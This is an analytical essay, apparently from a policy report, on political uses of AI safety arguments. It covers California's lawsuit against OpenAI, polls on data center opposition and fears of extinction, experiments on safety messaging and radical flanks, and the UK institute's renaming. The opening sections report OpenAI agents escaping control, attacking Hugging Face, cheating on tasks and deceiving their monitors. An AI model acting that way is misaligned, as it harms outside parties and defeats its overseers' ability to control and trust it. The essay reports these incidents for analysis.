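Bonta had taken a softer approach in 2025. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and could delay or block it. They wrote to OpenAI that the recent deaths connected with ChatGPT were unacceptable. When The San Francisco Standard asked how the company should fix the problem, Bonta replied, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025).

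By November 2026, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the case the first that a state had filed over the cyberattacks.

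Bonta describes OpenAI's models much as an alignment researcher might. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he accuses the company of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. But in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and contrasts this explanation with "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok." He did not present the models' behavior as a step toward extinction.

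Bonta accepted that agents had escaped and attacked another company, but he objected to blaming them instead of OpenAI. Publicly dismissing the danger is one sign that someone is using a safety argument for other aims, but Bonta does not seem to have been doing that. A prosecutor has good reason to hold the company responsible, since he cannot sue an agent. His case shows that a state can seek limits on uncontrolled AI without asking a court to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

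Money is probably secondary in California's case. Bonta asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, they would total $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total could therefore be large, but an order governing how the company tests its models would affect the danger more directly.

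California's claim of public nuisance suits that purpose better than a claim of deception. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with a whole community, such as factory fumes, and a court can order those responsible to stop. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's value to society. OpenAI would not escape this claim by advertising its models more modestly. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California had singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case is still in its first weeks.

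### Grieving parents and a competitor

Families who sue over a death must tie their argument to a particular injury. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old California boy said ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week later. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions were filed in California courts that November. The plaintiffs asked for chatbots to end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact when a user talks of suicide. By November 2026, OpenAI also faced more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

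These families still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the deaths, which may be difficult when a person was already ill or in despair. But the remedies they seek match the harm they allege, and without the conversations the parents would have no grounds or reason to sue. They are not using safety arguments to pursue another aim.

Musk's suit against OpenAI is harder to interpret because it could have served both AI safety and his commercial interests. He helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and asked the courts to hold it to its nonprofit promises. Such an order might have made OpenAI more careful, and it would also have made raising money harder for xAI's strongest rival.

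Musk asked a court to restrain OpenAI, a rival, while his company xAI asked a court to lift a restraint Colorado had placed on it. Together, these requests make the commercial interest easier to see. But the restraints were different, and someone could sincerely believe that OpenAI should keep its promises and that Colorado should not regulate how a chatbot treats race. Musk had also warned about AI long before he had an AI company to protect.

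### When a court has to judge motive

A plaintiff's motive seldom matters in court. A judge can order a polluter to stop even if the neighbor who sued did so out of spite. Motive matters more when someone accuses the government of punishing speech. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

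In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

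The government argued that Anthropic's attempt to set limits on its models was a security hazard. Because Anthropic alleged retaliation, the California court had to consider why officials had acted. Courts have not had to consider motive in the state suits against OpenAI. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI comes closest to raising the question, and if the company made it a legal defense, a judge might have to ask why Bonta sued. Otherwise, the courts can decide whether OpenAI endangered the public without considering what any attorney general hoped to gain.

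## Polls on what opponents of AI fear

Polls are the best evidence about opponents of AI who don't write bills or court filings, including the millions of Americans who oppose data centers without belonging to any campaign. They help show whether a politician who mentions extinction in a speech against a data center is repeating his voters' reason for opposing it. The polls of 2026 suggest that few of these voters are thinking about losing control of AI. When pollsters let opponents of data centers explain themselves, most talk about water, electricity and their towns. When a pollster raises the subject, large majorities also say that AI might threaten human survival.

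### How opposition grew

In August 2025, Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy, found that 43 percent of voters supported a data center near their home and 42 percent opposed one, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026). When Heatmap's pollster asked again from August 8 to 13, 2026, 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

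Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey of 1,000 adults from March 2 to 18, 2026. Gallup asked whether they would favor or oppose building an AI data center in their area. Seventy-one percent opposed it, and 48 percent of all those surveyed were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant.

Opposition looks smaller when a poll lets people say they neither support nor oppose data centers, an option Gallup did not offer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19 opposed new data centers in their area, 14 percent supported them, and 25 percent said they did neither.

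Opposition to local AI data centers crosses party lines, though it is stronger among Democrats than Republicans. Quinnipiac University released a poll of registered voters on September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 85 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their community.

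Many people are still forming a view of data centers. Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January, and *How to Rebrand Data Centers* quotes its finding that 39 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent thought they were mostly good. More than half gave neither answer. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that opinion had worsened by Pew's next survey, in August, but that many people were still unsure or unfamiliar with the subject.

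Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy described the result as a "NIMBY" rallying cry, and Gallup used the same phrase. Strictly, the label fits only opponents who object to data centers in their own communities but not elsewhere. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and the share opposing them in their own communities was only somewhat higher. In another poll, cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), just 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

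### Reasons in people's own words

Gallup returned to the subject in April and asked 2,054 adults to write down why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. About one in five worried about traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share worried about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI.

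Gallup sorted the answers about AI into two categories, negative views of AI (14 percent) and specific concerns about it (13 percent). One person's answer could fall into both, so Andy Masley calculates in *I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers* that between 14 and 27 percent of opponents mentioned AI at all. The share who fear a catastrophe must be lower, because someone who thinks chatbots are useless also has a negative view of AI.

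A poll of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University in early September produced a similar order of concerns. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32 percent gave water or the environment as their biggest worry, 21 percent the effect on communities and resources, 18 percent a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10 percent concerns about its regulation. The two answers about AI total 28 percent, close to the top of Masley's range.

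Water was also the most common concern at a hearing on a proposed data center in Howell Township, Michigan, where almost two-thirds of the speakers raised it. The speakers volunteered, so they may not represent their neighbors. Some may also have feared superintelligence but raised only issues the township could do something about, such as wells.

### What happens when the pollster supplies the reasons

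In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centers which of three listed reasons applied to them. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) gives the results as 72 percent for electricity costs, 64 percent for water and 41 percent for noise. AI was not on the list. When Gallup asked an open question a few weeks later, 18 percent named water, although public opinion had had little time to change.

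When a poll offers a longer list of concerns, more respondents endorse each item on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, had Morning Consult ask 2,202 registered voters in July about six possible effects of data centers. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that between 73 and 77 percent were concerned about each one. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute listed five factors, including AI development, and asked how much each had influenced people's judgment. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that close to 80 percent considered all five. When the same researchers asked an open question, opponents wrote mostly about water, resources and the environment.

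People answering an open question give the reasons that come to mind first, and most stop after one or two. They may not mention a real but vague unease that is hard to put into words. A list reminds people of reasons they had not thought of, and agreeing with one more takes no effort. Open answers are therefore better evidence of what people have in mind, while lists show which arguments they would accept. A campaigner looking for a safety argument to borrow would learn more from the lists.

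### How many people fear extinction

Wording matters even more in polls about human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers the October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos. The Democratic analyst David Shor published his figures soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports the results of a poll of adults.

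| Source | Date in 2026 | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May 29 to June 3 (3,008 registered voters) | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC News | October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Shor, in Zvi Mowshowitz | Early autumn | It is very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% |
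| Quinnipiac University | September 30 (release) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Part of the increase from Jain's figure may be real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after his poll ended. The wording of the questions can explain why the October figure is about half of Shor's, but events cannot. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned and tell ABC that the risk was not high.

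Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents, so loss of control was the less common worry even among a public that says it fears for human survival.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Because people could rate both as very important, the poll cannot show which they would choose over the other.

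### What a fear weighs in a vote

Jain's poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6 percent included AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Out of 1,000 such voters, about 270 would think extinction likely, and only about 20 of those would also rank AI among their top two issues. Another 40 would rank AI that highly without expecting extinction. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI presumably had other concerns, such as jobs. The numbers are small enough for rounding to matter, but they suggest that a politician seeking the votes of people most concerned about AI had little reason to talk about extinction that June.

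AI has become a higher priority for Americans since then. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report by Boudreau (2026) for Navigator Research, found that 16 percent named it as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December, though it was still far behind the cost of living. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, yet it ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

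Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 percent of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The question mentions only that one difference between candidates, but real candidates also differ on health care, immigration and the economy, and a voter who wants guardrails may care more about all of those. The same poll asked which party would handle seven issues better. Sixteen percent had no opinion on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on each of the other issues, so many voters had not yet connected AI with a party.

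### Three readings of the backlash

Masley thinks the backlash is about data centers themselves and what people believe they do to water, power and bills. He blames years of alarming news coverage, much of which he considers misleading. He argues that if the backlash were aimed at technology companies, people would also oppose Amazon's warehouses, which are popular. Masley worries about catastrophic AI risk himself, and admits that his explanation is convenient for him because he has spent so long correcting claims about data centers.

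Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center support him most strongly. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between its spring and summer surveys, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly (42 percent, then 39). Concern about AI's effect on the environment did grow. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it in 2026, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

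Timing alone does not settle the matter, because people may have disliked AI all along and found something to oppose only when a developer arrived. Annenberg's comparison of users and nonusers is stronger evidence. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. If that expectation drove opposition to data centers, heavy users should have been much less opposed to them, but 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers.

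An essay in Vox on data center moratoria argued instead that people oppose the buildings because they dread AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also doubts that the stated reasons are the real ones. It notes that data centers now have less support than coal plants, which cause deaths in the surrounding area, and that arguments about costs and benefits win over only a few percent of people, even when people believe them. That would be the third sign of a borrowed argument, a demand that persists after the danger has been addressed. Masley had cited a survey in which support seemed to jump 31 points once voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the point after a reader noticed that the figure counted everyone who became more supportive by any amount.

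The comparison with coal is weaker than it looks, because people act on the harms they believe in, and someone who has read that data centers drain wells may never have read about deaths from coal smoke.

A randomized experiment in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) gives the Vox reading better support. It compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The report concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data center. Masley himself noticed that people like an AI data center less than an ordinary one, though he thinks its size could be the reason.

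In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who think those leaders are greedy may vote against their building without expecting AI to kill them. The experiment's results are therefore at least as consistent with a backlash against powerful companies as with fear of the technology.

David Krueger goes further than Vox. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that midterm voters wanted a pause on AI development itself. He notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, and that Greg Abbott lost the governorship of Texas to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centers. He also cites polls in which a pause is popular with both parties. Krueger founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, and he wants a pause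 enforced through the chips used for AI.

Polls partly support his claim. When Quinnipiac University offered four choices about the pace of AI, 47 percent said companies should slow down. Another 30 percent chose something like the pause he describes, saying companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People who would rather slow down might still support a pause if a pollster asked only about that.

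The elections are poor evidence of what opponents of AI fear. The ballot measures concerned data centers, so voters worried about their water bills would have voted the same way as those worried about superintelligence. Hinojosa, a Democrat, ran in a year when voters preferred her party for control of the House by 51 to 39 percent, and her victory may have owed as much to that as to voters' views about AI.

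All three readings have a statistical problem, because two majority opinions can overlap even when they are unrelated. Suppose that 73 percent of a town fear for human survival and 73 percent oppose a data center. At least 46 percent must hold both opinions, and about 53 percent would if the two were unrelated. An advocate could truthfully announce that about half the town opposes the data center and fears extinction, but that would not show why those people oppose the data center.

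A better test compares people who have the fear with people who don't. Gallup did this for worry about the quality of the environment and found that 78 percent of those who worried opposed a local data center, against 52 percent of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the supply and cost of energy, at 73 percent against 65 percent. If the same comparison for fear of extinction showed a gap as wide as the environmental one, Krueger and Vox would have a much stronger case. For now Masley's reading fits the polls best, though hostility to AI or its makers probably matters to a substantial minority of opponents.

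Opposition to data centers is therefore weak evidence of public support for laws to prevent AI catastrophes. In a second essay, Masley writes that opponents of data centers may still become allies of AI safety, but that their views on data centers reveal little about their views on advanced AI. Most of the 75 percent in Heatmap's poll have not demanded protection from superintelligence, so a campaigner who says they have is overstating public support.

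### Followers and leaders

Polls can show whether voters have the fears a leader claims to speak for, but not whether the leader shares them. They can also make the leader's motives harder to judge, because politicians and campaigners study polls before choosing their words. Navigator Research, for example, publishes messaging guidance along with its surveys.

Ocasio-Cortez's decision to leave human survival out of her June announcement made political sense, since few voters ranked AI among their main concerns and most opponents talked about water and bills. She could have made the same decision whether or not she worried about superintelligence.

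Food & Water Watch began campaigning on extinction risk from AI in September, at the same time as the sharp rise in public attention that Shor measured. That timing is consistent with either a calculated change or a sincere one. A survey of the group's members could show how many agreed with the new campaign, but finding out why the staff began it would require reading their emails or seeing what they do after public attention fades.

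## Experiments on safety messages and those who deliver them

Unlike polls of existing opinion, experiments can show how a message affects people, because researchers randomly assign who reads which version. They can therefore help test the fear that AI safety researchers lose credibility when other movements borrow their arguments. For this to happen, safety arguments must win support, or movements would gain nothing by borrowing them. People must then connect the borrowers with the researchers who first gave the warning, and trust those researchers less as a result. Experimenters have tested parts of this process, mostly in campaigns about climate change and animals.

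### Whether "safety" wins support

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between imaginary plans for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied three features of each plan: whether its purpose was "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms made its rules, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of plans, three each for AI at work, in policing and in war.

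People chose plans aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than plans aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The 12-point gap understates the preference because it includes pairs in which both plans had the same aim. A rough calculation from the design suggests that about 60 percent chose safety when the aims differed. The preference was similar on the political left and right and in all three settings. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

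A politician who wants support from both parties therefore has a reason to present an AI law as a safety measure. But Lundgren and Tallberg varied the purpose of a plan, not how the same plan was described. They did not test, for example, whether support for a halt to data centers changes when it is described as protection from AI rather than protection for wells. Participants could also have taken "harms" to mean a layoff or a wrongful arrest as easily as extinction, so the result shows the appeal of safety in the broad sense.

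Party differences appear when safety means controlling what an AI system may produce. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four qualities were in choosing an AI service.

| Quality | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
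| Safety (no illegal, dangerous or harmful content) | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Less bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Supporters of the Democratic Party and the German Greens rated all four qualities, including safety, higher than other people did. Safety rated only 0.11 points above reducing bias in the United States, compared with 0.54 in Germany, so an official who relabeled a campaign against biased chatbots as a safety campaign might gain little in the United States. These figures come from an ordinary survey in which everyone rated all four items, and each item described a different measure, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of the word "safety".

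Extinction seems to be a less useful theme for campaigners than harms to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups and want messages that mobilize people. If they are right, an environmental group that adds extinction to a campaign about water is choosing a weaker argument, which is slight evidence that it is sincere. But the test predates the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

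### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

People who work on bias, privacy or misinformation complain that warnings of extinction distract from the damage AI is already doing. If they are right, anyone who spreads such warnings does harm, whether or not they believe them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The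 New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

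| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, they even raised concern about present harms. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

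Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to see whether such results would replicate, and this one didn't. The figures they report for the larger sample imply a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, which is consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

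These ratings don't measure whether concern about extinction takes time or money away from work on bias, and a larger sample would not change that. A person can rate both risks a 9, but a legislature has limited time. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on loss of control, it has only six left for other subjects such as biased hiring software, even if every member now cares more about bias than before. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice. The experiments also measured opinions right after a single reading, whereas newspapers repeat their themes for years.

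For institutions, the best available analysis is philosophical. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. A further premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

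Swoboda and colleagues reject the claim about investment and reply that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks. They cite Google as a company that responded to a present harm when it withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Their legislative example is California, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

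These examples refute the claim that politicians ignore present harms, but a smaller distraction could still exist. Removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so people who fear different harms would spend the same money differently. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, and for evidence about funders they rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023), which argues that the two concerns can coexist. Grunewald found that organizations working on AI ethics were still receiving money, but they might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. No experiment has tested this by randomly varying which topics foundation boards or legislatures consider.

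Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Leicht worries that jobs and data centers will push extinction off the agenda, whereas critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's data could show whether headlines about present harms reduce concern about extinction, because one group read only about those harms, but their article tests only the critics' claim.

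### Whether radical allies help or hurt moderates

Leicht also relied on research into the radical flank effect. In theory, extremists might make a movement's moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole movement look dangerous.

The main experiments are in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). The researchers had 1,116 Americans read about two animal-rights groups. In every version of the text, one group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, demonstrated peacefully. The other marched peacefully in some versions, while in the rest it blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes called for violence against farmers.

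The violent tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale, and raised support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25. In a 1,656-person experiment on climate groups, support for the moderates also rose, from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen reader who had read about violent radicals would support the moderates more than a randomly chosen reader who had not about 54 times in 100. The effect did not depend on the reader's party.

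Simpson and colleagues also varied what the other group wanted. In some versions it wanted better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and in others a slow or an immediate end to fossil fuels. These differences had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Opponents of data centers differ from AI safety researchers mostly in their aims, and they usually express them through petitions and public hearings. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that such allies would help or hurt the researchers. But Simpson and colleagues studied groups within one movement, so it is unclear whether the effect extends to neighboring movements.

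They also acknowledge that their design favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. Later work has made the effect look less dependable:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments with invented newspaper articles. Among 485 people in Britain, violent radicals raised support for the moderates. Among 455 Americans, the contrast mainly lowered support for the radicals.
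- In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, *They're going too far*, radicals helped a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions gained nothing.
- A climate experiment that WWTF (2026), a research fund in Vienna, describes in its digest found that the effect depended on the reader's politics and disappeared over longer periods.
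- A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarizes, found effects in both directions. Harm to the moderates was more likely when the radicals used violence.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters but increased concern about climate change. AI safety researchers could similarly lose public sympathy even as more people come to believe their warning.

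No one seems to have run a radical flank experiment on AI protests. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which draws lessons from European protests against genetically modified crops, noted that as of 2023 there had been no significant research on whether AI protests work.

The Austrian result is the most useful for judging Leicht's fear that the public will be unable to tell moderates from militants. Simpson and colleagues likewise expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that two factions are one group. Critics of Humans First tried to do this by publicizing the group's start-up money from the Center for AI Safety. When the center broke with John Sherman after his remarks about burning down the labs, it distanced itself in the way that had helped the Austrian moderates, but nobody measured the effect.

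### What politicization does to trust in evidence

Borrowing could also discredit the evidence on AI risk, if people came to see the research as serving one side. The closest experiment, Bolsen and Druckman's *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), concerns fracking, which releases oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid, and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon used in energy and electronics. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which Druckman co-wrote, summarizes the experiment.

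Participants in 12 conditions read different combinations of material and rated their support for one of the technologies from 1 to 7. Scientific information could raise support, while politicized information could lower it below the control group's level. The researchers had expected politicized information to make people reason toward a conclusion they already favored.

Bolsen and Druckman then gave some participants a warning against politicized information, others a correction, and others a prompt to weigh the evidence evenhandedly. Among people who had seen the politicized material, all three remedies raised the share who rated their support at 5 or more.

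A safety researcher could try the same remedies. She might warn reporters in advance that groups with other aims will cite her results, and explain what the results do and don't support. If a campaign used her paper on uncontrolled agents to argue against a data center that stores bank records, she could publish a correction. It is uncertain how much the correction would help. In October 2025 researchers were still arguing about whether corrections of scientific misinformation work, and *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defended one way of combining the results of past experiments.

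The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Bolsen and Druckman measured support for a technology, and a person can turn against fracking without losing trust in geologists. In their experiment, the scientific information favored the technology, and politicizing that information reduced support. Much AI safety research warns of danger, so politicizing it might instead make people doubt the danger and worry less about AI.

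### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured whether people trust AI safety researchers less after seeing them alongside groups with other aims, though the fear of lost credibility assumes they do. Rhein, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, asks the closest question, which is whether parties known for radical demands have more trouble winning public support for a climate policy, whatever it contains. But this concerns support for a policy, not trust in the scientists behind it.

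An experiment on AI could use one short news article about a bill that requires independent testing of frontier models before release. Every reader would see the same bill and the same argument about loss of control. Only the people around the researchers would change:

| Version | What the article reports |
|---|---|
| Researchers alone | Safety researchers endorse the bill |
| Neutral partner | They endorse it jointly with an engineers' association |
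| Data-center opponents | They endorse it jointly with a coalition against local data centers |
| Stated difference | The same coalition joins them, but they say they take no position on data centers |
| Partisan figure | They endorse it jointly with a well-known Republican or Democrat, chosen at random |
| Uninvited use | The coalition quotes the researchers in a campaign they have not joined |

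The experiment needs a neutral partner because any joint endorsement might change how people see the researchers. If trust fell when the researchers appeared with the coalition but not when they appeared with the engineers, the coalition's other aims would be the likely reason. The version with a stated difference would test whether the Austrian remedy works for AI. The version with uninvited use is closest to borrowing, since researchers can decline an alliance but cannot stop anyone from quoting them.

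The experiment would mainly measure trust in the researchers, with separate questions about their competence and honesty, because a reader might consider them expert but politically motivated. Readers would also rate how serious the danger is and how strongly they support the bill. Trust could fall while support for the bill rose. Someone who expects only one chance to pass a law might accept that result, but someone who expects to give many more warnings might not.

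The experiment would need about 5,600 people who identify with a party, roughly half the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Each version would need about 800 readers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the ones Simpson and colleagues found. The partisan version would need twice as many because its effect may depend on the reader's party. If a Republican's endorsement raised trust by 0.3 points among Republicans and lowered it by the same amount among Democrats, the two changes would cancel out in the average.

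The researchers should question the same people again a month later, since the flank effect in the study that WWTF describes faded. Even then, one invented article could not reproduce the effect of years of news about who is allied with whom. Many readers will also have no prior opinion of AI safety researchers, so the experiment would partly measure first impressions. Repeating it with legislative staff would reduce this problem, because they already hear from safety researchers and have to decide whose warnings to pass on.

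## How officials and rivals treat safety claims

Officials decide whose warnings to act on without waiting for such an experiment. Since early 2025, two governments have removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and an adviser to President Trump has repeatedly accused a leading AI company of spreading fear to get the rules it wants. The reasons these officials gave help show whether safety claims lost credibility because they were associated with other causes.

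### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain's AI Safety Institute tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's subjects are weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

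The government had launched the institute in 2023 to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle nevertheless insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

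Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that other parts of his department would continue to work on bias. He also kept the founders' main worry on the agenda, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Despite its new name, the institute therefore still served people who feared catastrophe, but it no longer had a place for people who worked on bias.

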